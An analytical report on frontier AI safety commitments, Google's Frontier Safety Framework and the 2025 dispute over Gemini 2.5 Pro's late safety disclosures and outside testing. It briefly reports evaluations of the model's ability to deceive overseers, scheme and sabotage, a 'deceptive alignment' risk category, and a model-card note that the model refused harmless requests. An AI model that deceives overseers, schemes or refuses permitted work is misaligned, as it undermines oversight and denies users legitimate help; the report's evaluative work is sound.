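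Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has kept its commitments. The two host governments did not give themselves that role, and the text has no complaints procedure. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that when the magazine asked Britain's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Some people who welcomed the commitments in the government's press release saw them as a beginning. Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

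No one was responsible for judging whether companies kept their promises, and some did not keep the only one with a deadline, which was to publish a safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve developers that had published one. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories that had not, among them Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. All six remained on the list of signatories.

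### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before it promised in Seoul to have one.

The framework is Google's answer to commitment II. It revolves around critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. To define one, staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and then identify the minimum abilities it would need. The current version has such levels for four areas:

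- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour;
- AI research itself, where a model might speed up or take over the development of more powerful models.

Some of these levels are easier to recognise than others. Google would probably notice if a model reached the higher of the two levels for AI research, which requires it to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The level for manipulation requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, a definition Google calls exploratory.

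### How one threshold works: cyber-attacks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies a critical capability level to a particular model. The level for cyber-attacks is called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with what they could do without generative AI.

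Google's researchers began by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of that phase AI might come to automate. These estimates give a rough picture of where a capable model would save attackers the most money.

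The company then ran "early-warning evaluations", which test for abilities relevant to a critical capability level. For cyber-attacks, these are hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test, but in a newer version it solved none of the 13 from start to finish.

Google compares such results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the company looks more closely and prepares its response. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level, kept its existing safeguards and released the model.

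The two scores make that conclusion plausible. The older test had become too easy to reveal much, and the newer one contained whole tasks that the model could not complete. But neither the level's definition nor the framework contains a score that would count as reaching it. Outsiders can learn which tests Google ran and how the model did, but they must trust the company's experts on what the results mean. Google does allow a margin for error by adding safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level.

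Under the current framework, Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level. Staff must first strengthen the safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" inside Google must then agree before the model goes to the public. The framework also recommends a level of security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

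When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's model adds little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Commitment IV contains no such allowance, and the companies that signed it promised to keep risks below their thresholds whatever their competitors did.

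### Four versions in two years

Google has revised the framework three times since May 2024, on dates that Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists.

- **Version 1.0 (17 May 2024)** covered autonomy, biosecurity, cyber security and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies.
- **Version 2.0 (4 February 2025)** appeared six days before the Paris summit. It divided the risks into misuse by people and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025)). In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the Seoul commitments as an important step towards common standards. This version was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.
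- **Version 3.0 (22 September 2025)** added the critical level for harmful manipulation, which AiNews' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* considered the most significant change. It also described the risk assessment in more detail.
- **Version 3.1 (17 April 2026)** added tracked capability levels, a lower tier for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach a critical level for misuse, with measures against insiders and well-funded criminals.

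Version 3.1 still appears to be in force. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments for critical and tracked levels, as that version requires.

The revisions can change a model's result. With version 3.0, Google began to judge models more by the harm they would probably add in the real world and less by their abilities in isolation. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the earlier approach, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross it under the new one, although it scored better on some biology tests. The new approach may well be more accurate, and Google disclosed the change, as the Seoul text requires for such changes. However, readers cannot compare the two results directly.

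*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a staff member of the research group GovAI, supports the lower tier and the tighter security but argues that the tier's limits are poorly defined. For weapons risks, the definitions of the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins.

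The framework addresses commitments VI to VIII less fully than commitment II. Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed", but does not specify when or what it would show them. Google also "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it should not be releasing a model in that situation anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve developers, found similar vagueness across the industry. It calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already used by its peers would score only 54%, three times the median score.

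Google promises to review the framework, and its adherence to it, at least once a year. Its corporate governance bodies receive the results. The governance section, new in version 3.1, is a single paragraph. GovAI points out in its analysis that the section does not specify who can block a launch or what happens when Google's teams disagree.

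## What did the UK parliamentarians accuse Google DeepMind of, and on what facts?

The parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without being as open about outside testing as Google had promised in Seoul. They published their open letter to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, on 29 August 2025, 157 days after the model became public. TIME had seen the letter in advance. By then Google had published a model card, expanded it and followed it with a long technical report, so the accusation depends on what the company disclosed and when.

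| Date (2025) | Day | What Google released or said | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, labelled "experimental" | Nothing |
| 3 April | 9 | An explanation for the missing model card | Nothing |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page version of the card | That there were some |
| Late June | About 90 | A technical report | What they tested and much of what they found, but no names |
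| 29 August | 157 | A statement to TIME | UK AISI and three other names |

### The "experimental" release

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark scores on 25 March but published nothing about its safety. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted a statement that a company spokesperson had first sent the reporters on 2 April. The spokesperson said Google had run two kinds of internal test before the release. Development evaluations track a model while its builders are still improving it. Assurance evaluations, which staff outside the building team carry out, inform the decision to release it. The spokesperson described model cards as "forthcoming", but Google had not published one when the article appeared on 9 April, 15 days after it advertised the scores.

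The statement did not address whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. The omission was significant because Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. This question later became the core of the parliamentarians' complaint.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the technology site TechCrunch a reason for the missing card. According to TIME, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, but that this was a limited, experimental release to collect feedback and improve the model. Doshi said Google would publish a card when it launched the production version.

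The release was too large for this policy, which would be reasonable for a small trial. TIME reports that days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its free service, hundreds of millions of people, and had posted on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the campaign, dates free access for anyone to 25 March itself.

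Google also relabelled the model without changing it. Its first card, published on 16 April, called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". A footnote in a later version of the card said this was the same model Google now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The model that received a card on day 22 was therefore the same one that had lacked a card on day 9 because it was experimental. In Google's favour, Doshi had promised a card only at the production launch, and this one came two months before Google made the model generally available on 17 June.

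### What the first model card contained

TIME counted eight pages in the first card and Fortune counted six. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has eight, including the cover. Fortune may have left out the cover and the last page, which has little on it except a list of six safeguards. Only about two of the pages concern safety.

Those two pages describe the kinds of testing Google did, including human and automated red-teaming and tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. They also mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that reviewed the results and made the release decisions. But they give results for only some of this work. They report five automated measurements, all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke Google's content rules in text conversations 3.6 percentage points less often than the old one. Google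 did not publish the rate for either model, so a reader could not tell whether this was a fall from 40% or from 4%. For the assurance evaluations, Google reported "low violation rates" without a figure.

There were no results from the Frontier Safety Framework tests and no mention of anyone outside Google. Google wrote under known safety limitations that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The company promised a further report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

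In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager". To explain its gaps, he suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Alternatively, it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments.

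The spokesperson also said that Google would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that this might leave out specialised versions that can behave very differently from the original model, such as one that Google had trained further for cyber security.

### The cyber warning on day 34

On 28 April Google replaced the short card with a 17-page one that contained the missing results. Google had tested the model for four kinds of severe risk: weapons, cyber-attacks, AI research, and the ability to deceive its overseers. The model had not reached a critical capability level in any of them, but it had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, one of the two cyber levels.

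At the time, Google defined that level as enough help with high-impact cyber-attacks to cut their overall cost at least tenfold, compared with the AI tools of 2024. A revised version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, says that crossing the alert threshold meant Google thought revisions of the model might reach the critical level "in the next few months". Google therefore planned to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

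Much of the evidence came from a new set of 48 hacking challenges. In each one, the model had to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Together they covered four skills: researching a target, building hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden. Google ran them on successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by the March version | Solved by the May version | Solved in the June report |
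|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (college student) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Medium (graduate student) | 28 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Hard (experienced professional) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

For the June figures, Google let the model try each challenge dozens of times and counted a single success as a solution. This is a sensible way to find the limits of what a model can do, but it does not mean that the model could reliably do half of a professional's hardest work. On an older set of 13 hard challenges, the model solved only one. Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical level seems fair on these numbers. But the crossing of the alert threshold was probably the most important safety finding Google published about the model, and the public had been using the model for 34 days before Google disclosed it. The first card, published 12 days before that disclosure, listed refusals and tone as the model's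 main limitations.

It is unclear whether Google knew about the finding when it released the model. In the first card, it wrote that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release", and listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among them. In the 9 May version, Google dropped "prior to release" from the equivalent sentence and moved the framework tests to their own section, where it explains that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

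That could mean Google relied on the older model's results when it released the new one and finished the dangerous-capability tests afterwards, as Bankston suspected. This would fit with the spokesperson's statement of 2 April, in which the spokesperson mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the framework tests. But the changes may also be ordinary redrafting, and neither version of the card gives dates for the tests.

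The shorter results also changed. In April, Google reported that the March model broke its rules on image questions 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported an improvement of 0.8 points for the same model. The reported gain in following instructions fell from 12.6 points to 4.3, while the gain in text safety rose from 3.6 to 7.0. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that readers should not compare the new figures with those in earlier cards. Google was honest about this, but the changes show how little anyone could have concluded from the five numbers in the first card.

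Google first mentioned outside testers in the longer card, where it said that it tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through "third party external testers". Google did not run its own open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks, but noted that the outside testers included chemistry in theirs. For that part of the assessment, readers had to rely on testers whom Google did not name and whose results it had not yet published.

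### The June report and the unnamed testers

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June, about three months after the public release. This was soon after general availability, so Google kept to the timetable it had set in the first card. The report covers the whole model family and is mostly about engineering and performance, but it has a long section on safety.

Part of that section covers external testing, and it is much more informative than the April card. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5*, the company paid a small number of civil society and commercial organisations to examine the model over several weeks. They had "black-box" access, which means that they could put questions to the model but not inspect its internal workings. They could also turn off the safety filters to the extent that the public version of the service allowed. They chose their own methods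 and wrote their reports independently. Google's specialists then reviewed the evidence and rated its severity. The groups examined five areas:

- **Deception and sabotage.** Testers gave the model goals that it could achieve only by deceiving someone, scheming or sabotaging another system. They found its scheming ability similar to that of other models, and not enough to cause catastrophic harm.
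- **Cyber-attacks.** They built simulated company networks with realistic flaws and found the model markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Specialists played the part of attackers and used the model to plan a mission. Its information was often accurate, but the steps were too general to enable an attack.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** Its answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail that an attacker would need.
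- **Harm to society.** Testers examined radicalisation and harm to democracy. Google passed their findings to its own teams but did not summarise them in the report.

These results are useful, and a company concerned only with appearances could have published much less. But the outside groups tested Preview 05-06, which Google released on 6 May, so they did this work at least six weeks after the public had the March version. They also did not test the final version that Google made generally available in June. Some outsiders may have seen an earlier version, since the April card already referred to external testers, but Google did not describe any outside test from before the 25 March release.

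Google did not name the groups. It says, in a general account of its process, that for models with new capabilities or much better performance it engages outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body". It does not identify the government body or say when that body receives a model. PauseAI claims in its background document that none of the technical reports state whether governments took part in testing. Google's statement nearly contradicts that claim. But Google has issued the report in slightly different versions, so the statement may not have been there in June, and it describes a general practice rather than a particular test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

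### PauseAI's campaign

PauseAI UK, the British branch of the activist group PauseAI, wrote to Hassabis in the parliamentarians' name after several months of campaigning. It had held a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025 (day 97). PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls this the group's biggest protest yet and lists the three demands that the letter later repeated word for word.

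The group ultimately wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems will be safe. But it told potential protesters that today's models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, and presented the protest as a way to establish good habits before the stakes rose. Its immediate request was only that Google keep promises it had already made. This was shrewd, because a politician who would never support a moratorium could still sign a letter about broken promises.

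PauseAI volunteers then emailed their MPs and asked them to sign. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that it was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies. PauseAI chose Google because the company's AI laboratory was nearby, in London.

### The charge under commitment VIII

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The letter specifically accuses the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the transparency that paragraph VIII requires, which includes explaining how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks.

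The letter also cites two other promises, which come from commitments I and VII. They are to test models before deployment, with input from independent evaluators as appropriate, and to be publicly transparent about the process. But the letter names only paragraph VIII, and PauseAI explains why in the background document. It argues that Google broke the "spirit" of commitment I by publishing late and leaving out external testing, but broke commitment VIII "explicitly" by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

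In April, Nolan and Kahn had described the missing report as an apparent breach of the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. The White House text is more specific about what a report on a new model must contain, so in some ways it would have been a stronger basis for a complaint about the first model card. But Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so British politicians could more naturally object to the breach of a promise made there.

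The letter supports the charge with four statements of fact:

- **No safety report accompanied the release on 25 March.** This is correct, and Google has not disputed it.
- **"A month later", only a "minimal" model card appeared, without substantive detail on external evaluations.** This seems to run two documents together. The minimal card came after 22 days and said nothing about external evaluations. The card that came after about a month, on day 34, was 17 pages long and is hard to describe as minimal, though it did little more than mention external testers.
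- **Google refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part.** Nolan and Kahn's account supports this, although "did not answer" would be more exact than "refused".
- **Anyone on the internet could use the model.** This is also correct, and it is the letter's answer to the "experimental" label. The signatories argue that Google had therefore deployed the model "in every meaningful sense".

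The letter does not mention the June report, which is a serious omission because by 29 August Google had published several pages on what outside groups had tested and found. Someone who read only the letter would think the public still had nothing but a thin model card. The background document mentions later technical reports, so PauseAI knew about them. The letter's wording may date from the June campaign, when the longer report was just appearing.

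The omission weakens the complaint about detail but not the one about government testing, because neither the card nor the June report had disclosed whether UK AISI had tested this model.

In the rest of the letter, the signatories explain why they thought the alleged breach mattered. They cite Hassabis's view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, may arrive within five years. They also cite estimates by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of a 10% or greater chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They ask why others would take safety standards seriously if a company that had helped to establish them was among the first to abandon them. They do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself dangerous.

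### Three demands

The signatories asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use;
2. publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models;
3. state, for each model, which government agencies and other outside parties are testing it, and exactly when.

Each demand would fill a gap in the Seoul text, which doesn't define deployment, set a deadline for reports on models, or require companies to name testers. This makes the demands practical, but it is in tension with the accusation that Google broke its commitments, because the signatories were partly asking it to promise more. If Google had already promised all of this, they would only have needed to ask it to comply.

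The demands were also modest. None would have required Google to withdraw the model, delay the next one or give UK AISI access before a release. A company could meet the third demand by disclosing that no government had tested its model. The first demand would have the most effect, because Google could no longer postpone its safety documents by calling a public release experimental.

The letter does not call for legislation, but Miller did so separately, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation".

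### Who signed

TIME and Nolan both reported 60 signatories on the day of publication. PauseAI's page later listed 63, of whom fewer than a quarter were members of the House of Commons:

| Legislature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 |
| House of Lords | 22, including two bishops |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Welsh Parliament (Senedd) | 7 |

The term "UK parliamentarians" is accurate if it includes members of the devolved legislatures, who made up 27 of the 63. Those legislatures do not oversee UK AISI or negotiate with AI companies on Britain's behalf, so only the other 36 had a direct role in holding the British government to account on AI.

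The 14 MPs who signed the letter made up about 2% of the House of Commons. Eight of them were all the MPs that the Green Party and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, had at the time, four from each. Three more were from Labour, the governing party, which had about 400 MPs. Two were Conservatives and one was an independent. So few Labour signatures gave ministers little reason to fear a rebellion, but the range of parties made the letter harder to dismiss as partisan.

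The signatories included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a prominent campaigner on digital rights. George Freeman, one of the two Conservative MPs who signed, is a former science minister, and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee is a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

PauseAI published statements from six signatories, four of which are about transparency or who tested the model. Baroness Kidron, for instance, wanted to know the timeline and who had done the testing. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, wanted Google to "come clean" about its testing. Lord Browne warned that a "dangerous race" might follow if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

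The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, went further in an interview with TIME, comparing Google to a car manufacturer that releases a vehicle and asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is not quite fair, because Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and the letter does not accuse it of having done no tests. But Google published the full results a month after the release and would not say whether any government body had examined the model.

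The signatories acted as individuals, not on behalf of Parliament or a parliamentary committee. A Commons committee can hold an inquiry, question witnesses and publish a report to which the government is expected to respond. Hassabis had no duty to reply to the letter. The signatories addressed it only to him, so they asked nothing of the British government.

### Google's reply

On the day of publication, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME by email that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said that Google's models go through "rigorous safety checks" as part of development, including some by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The spokesperson gave Nolan the same statement and added that the company stood by its testing and reporting processes.

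Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts", including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. On day 157, this was the first time the company had named any of the model's outside testers, and the list may be incomplete. Google did not say who ran which of the tests in its June report, though Apollo Research probably did the work on scheming and sabotage, since it specialises in that.

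Within hours of its publication, the letter had led Google to answer the question that Nolan and Kahn had asked in April. If Google could name UK AISI and three other testers in August without causing harm, it could probably have named them in June, when it published their findings.

But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. The emailed statement referred to checks during the "development process", so someone who read only that statement might well assume that the institute had seen the model before the public did. Google could defend the phrase by arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in development until its general release in June, but this depends on the same view of an "experimental" release that the letter disputes.

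The order matters because UK AISI cannot influence a release decision that has already been made, though Google can still fix flaws the institute finds later. The reply also did not say how long after 25 March UK AISI received the model, which tests it ran or what it found.

Neither statement addressed the three demands. Google named testers for one model but did not promise to name them for later models. It also did not define "deployment" or give a timetable for its safety reports.

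## Did Google break its commitments?

Google probably broke one of the four promises that apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seoul commitment VIII required it to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models, but for five months it would not disclose whether any government had tested this one. The case that it broke the other three is weaker. Google published most of what it had promised, but late, though nobody had set a deadline. It has not disclosed the dates that would show whether it assessed the model's severe risks before release, as commitment I requires.

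Accounts of the dispute often merge three separate complaints:

- **Late publication.** The public had the model for 22 days before Google published a thin model card, and for 34 days before it published the results of its dangerous-capability tests.
- **No early access for UK AISI.** Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it.
- **Silence about testers.** Google did not name any outside tester until 29 August 2025.

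A company could publish a full report on launch day without having shown the model to any government, or give UK AISI a month with the model and never mention it. The parliamentarians' letter criticises Google for publishing late and not disclosing enough. Its signatories could not have complained that UK AISI got the model late, because Google disclosed that only in its reply to the letter. PauseAI was more careful than much of the coverage and alleged an explicit breach only of commitment VIII.

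| Promise | Strongest case for a breach | Strongest defence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, sixth commitment: report on each significant new model | No dangerous-capability results for 34 days | No deadline, and a full report followed | Kept, but late | Moderate |
| Seoul I: assess risks before deployment | Google may have finished its severe-risk tests after the release | It ran other tests first, and outside results count only "as appropriate" | Not proven | Low |
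| Seoul VII: be transparent about how it carries out I to VI | The public could not see how close the model was to a danger threshold | Its framework was public, and results followed | Kept in part, and late | Low |
| Seoul VIII: explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | No answer about governments for 157 days, even when reporters asked | No duty to name testers, and no deadline | Probably broken until 29 August 2025 | Moderate |

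Low confidence means that one new document could easily reverse the verdict.

### Does the "experimental" label matter?

If an experimental release was not a deployment, Google had no obligation to the public on 25 March, and most of the other arguments are irrelevant.

One version of this defence is reasonable. Developers learn a lot from letting people try unfinished models, and may test many versions that last only a few weeks. If each version needed a full safety report, developers would either write many poor reports or stop holding trials.

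That defence suits small trials, but Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of people. The White House commitment covers significant new "public releases", with no exception for unfinished ones, and Fortune (2025) concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" in scope. Calling a model experimental also doesn't reduce the risks the promises were meant to address, since the same model can give as much help with a cyber-attack under that name as under another.

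So the label fails as a defence, which is probably the clearest point in the dispute. But the label does help explain the delay, because Google seems to have timed its safety documents to the stages of a product launch, not to the date when the public could first use the model.

### Can a report be late if it has no deadline?

Google's best defence against the complaint of late publication is that it had not said when it would publish, so on a strict reading it could not be late. It had promised a report and eventually published a long one.

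This reading would let a company delay publication indefinitely, as long as it kept describing its report as "coming soon". People don't normally understand promises this way. If a builder agrees to repair a roof without setting a date, the owner can still complain when months pass and the work isn't done. English courts generally read a contract without a date as requiring performance within a reasonable time. What is reasonable depends on the promise's purpose, and since these reports are for people who use the models, that suggests publication at launch or very soon after.

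In an online discussion of the letter, one participant preferred a deadline of about a month after release, because a launch-day deadline might lead a company to rush its evaluations or push its safety staff to work on the wrong things. That risk is real, since a team under commercial pressure may well publish a worse report rather than delay the launch. But Google could have asked for a later deadline when it made the promise. Another participant pointed out that it could have committed to publishing within two months of a release, and then everyone would have known what to expect.

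Google published its main results a few days late by the one-month standard and more than a month late by the launch-day standard.

If Google had published only the 16 April card, it would have broken the White House commitment, because the card had no results on dangerous capabilities and almost nothing on what human testers had found when they tried to make the model misbehave. The 28 April card filled the most important gap and the June report went further, so "kept, but late" seems the fairest description. Confidence in this judgement is only moderate, because a reader who thinks a safety report is useless after launch could reasonably call the same facts a breach.

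Commitment VII is harder to judge. It may require only a published safety framework, which Google already had, or it may require an account of how the company applied that framework to each model, which Google did not give until 28 April at the earliest. Commitment II supports the stricter reading. Under it, companies monitor how close their models are to their danger thresholds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close enough to the cyber-attack threshold to set off an internal alert. It is hard to see how Google could be transparent about commitment II without disclosing this.

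Critics might have a stronger case under commitment VII if they focused on Google's failure to make clear who can stop a release. That commitment also covers commitment VI, under which companies assign responsibility for safety decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, found it still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. The first model card did name an internal council that made release decisions, but an outsider cannot tell whether that council could have refused to release Gemini 2.5 Pro if senior management wanted it out. Unlike a late report, which eventually arrives, this gap was still there more than a year later.

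### Did Google assess the model before releasing it?

Commitment I contains a firm promise to assess a model's risks before deployment and a much weaker one to consider the results of outside evaluations.

Google did some testing before the release. Its spokesperson said so in early April 2025, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. But Google's successive model cards leave it unclear whether this testing covered severe risks or whether Google relied on its Gemini 2.0 results for those.

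Even if Google ran those tests only after 25 March, it could still argue that it had assessed the risks, because an assessment need not be a test. An engineer who knows that a bridge can carry ten tonnes may not need to test it again before allowing eleven. Google's prediction was also right, since the new model did not reach a critical capability level.

Google's advertising of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a large advance weakens this argument. The bigger the improvement, the less can be inferred about the new model from the old one's results, and this model then crossed an alert threshold. A developer that relies on its previous model's results is most likely to misjudge the risk of the releases that matter most. The charge is unproven without the dates. If Google published them and they showed that it had run no severe-risk tests on any version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, a breach of commitment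 I would be more likely than not.

The complaint about UK AISI concerns the weaker promise, under which companies only have to consider outside results "as appropriate". Under that wording, Google probably did not break commitment I by not involving the institute until later.

The best reply is that "as appropriate" must require outside testing in some cases, and it is hard to think of a stronger case than the release of what Google itself described as the world's leading model. The practical obstacles were probably not very great, since Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. This is a good argument that Google ignored the purpose of the commitment, but a weaker one that Google broke it, because the text the companies signed let them decide when testing was appropriate.

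Some critics also infer that no outsider tested the model before its release, reasoning that if Google did not give it to a government institute it already worked with, it probably gave it to no one else. This is plausible but not certain. A commercial testing firm can sign a contract and start work within days, and the 28 April card mentions outside testers without dating their work. Still, when TIME asked about testing in August, an outside test before release would have been Google's strongest answer, and the article does not report one.

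### Why commitment VIII is the strongest charge

As of 28 August 2025, the day before the letter, Google had not disclosed in its publications whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Commitment VIII covers this disclosure, and Google had not explained when reporters asked in April.

Google has several possible defences:

- **It never promised to name its testers.** This is true, but it could have explained the government's role without naming anyone. A sentence such as "one government institute received the model after release" would have been enough.
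- **It had no deadline.** An explanation can reasonably wait until the testers have finished. But Google described the outside groups' findings at length in June, and could have added the sentence then.
- **Government testers want confidentiality.** There is something in this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart as examples. But a tester can keep its findings private without keeping its involvement secret. OpenAI named both institutes among the testers of its model GPT-5.5.
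- **It named the testers in the end.** This ended the breach but did not undo it. Google also disclosed the names to a magazine on the day that 60 politicians complained, which is not the same as putting them in the model's own documents.

The strongest defence against this verdict is that Commitment VIII may require only a general account of how outsiders take part, and the technical report's brief mention of "a government body" could count as one. If the June version already contained that mention, the breach may have ended then, or there may have been no breach, only an unhelpful refusal by Google to discuss a single model. However, the mention did not let readers work out whether the practice had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

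The critics' best-supported charge is also the least important for safety, because Google could have answered it with one sentence that would not have made the model any safer. The lack of early access for UK AISI matters much more, but the commitments barely cover it. This may be why people who agree on all the facts disagree about how serious the affair was.

### The argument on LessWrong

One such disagreement took place on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. It began with Zach Stein-Perlman, whose websites AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims assess what AI developers do to prevent catastrophes. Stein-Perlman is not known for being lenient with these companies, but disliked the parliamentarians' complaint.

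Stein-Perlman had three objections. The first was that most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, so demands for information should not focus on public launches. The second was that Google had not necessarily broken any promise, because neither the Seoul promise to report on capabilities nor the White House promise to publish reports specifies a date. The third was that other companies did far worse, and that Google was at worst third-best at publishing evaluation results, well ahead of Meta and xAI.

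In reply, another user pointed to PauseAI's clause-by-clause document and to Google's admission that UK AISI had received the model only after release. The user said the letter had understated the problem. In the user's view, the report's month-long delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, despite having promised to.

Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5. But Stein-Perlman added that perhaps these particular commitments were just not of much personal concern.

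This informal exchange proves little about the facts, but the concession carries some weight because it came from a well-informed person who had started on the other side. "Not fully" also seems about right. The point about internal use still holds. A company that deploys a model among its own staff for months before launch may run serious risks that no launch-day report would reveal. One participant answered that Google's promises were about public releases, and that if nobody held it to those, later promises about internal use would be worth less.

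Participants also suggested that reputation, as well as geography, was a reason for choosing Google when others were worse, because Google's reputation for safety was fairly good while Meta's and xAI's were already poor. This is a sensible reason for choosing a target, but it does not make Google's conduct any worse.

### What rivals published in 2025

| Model | Release in 2025 | What the developer published about safety |
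|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | A report after 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | A short card after 22 days and fuller results after 34 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April | A card at launch, without scores from tests for severe risks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | No separate safety report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | Nothing by 29 August, according to TIME |

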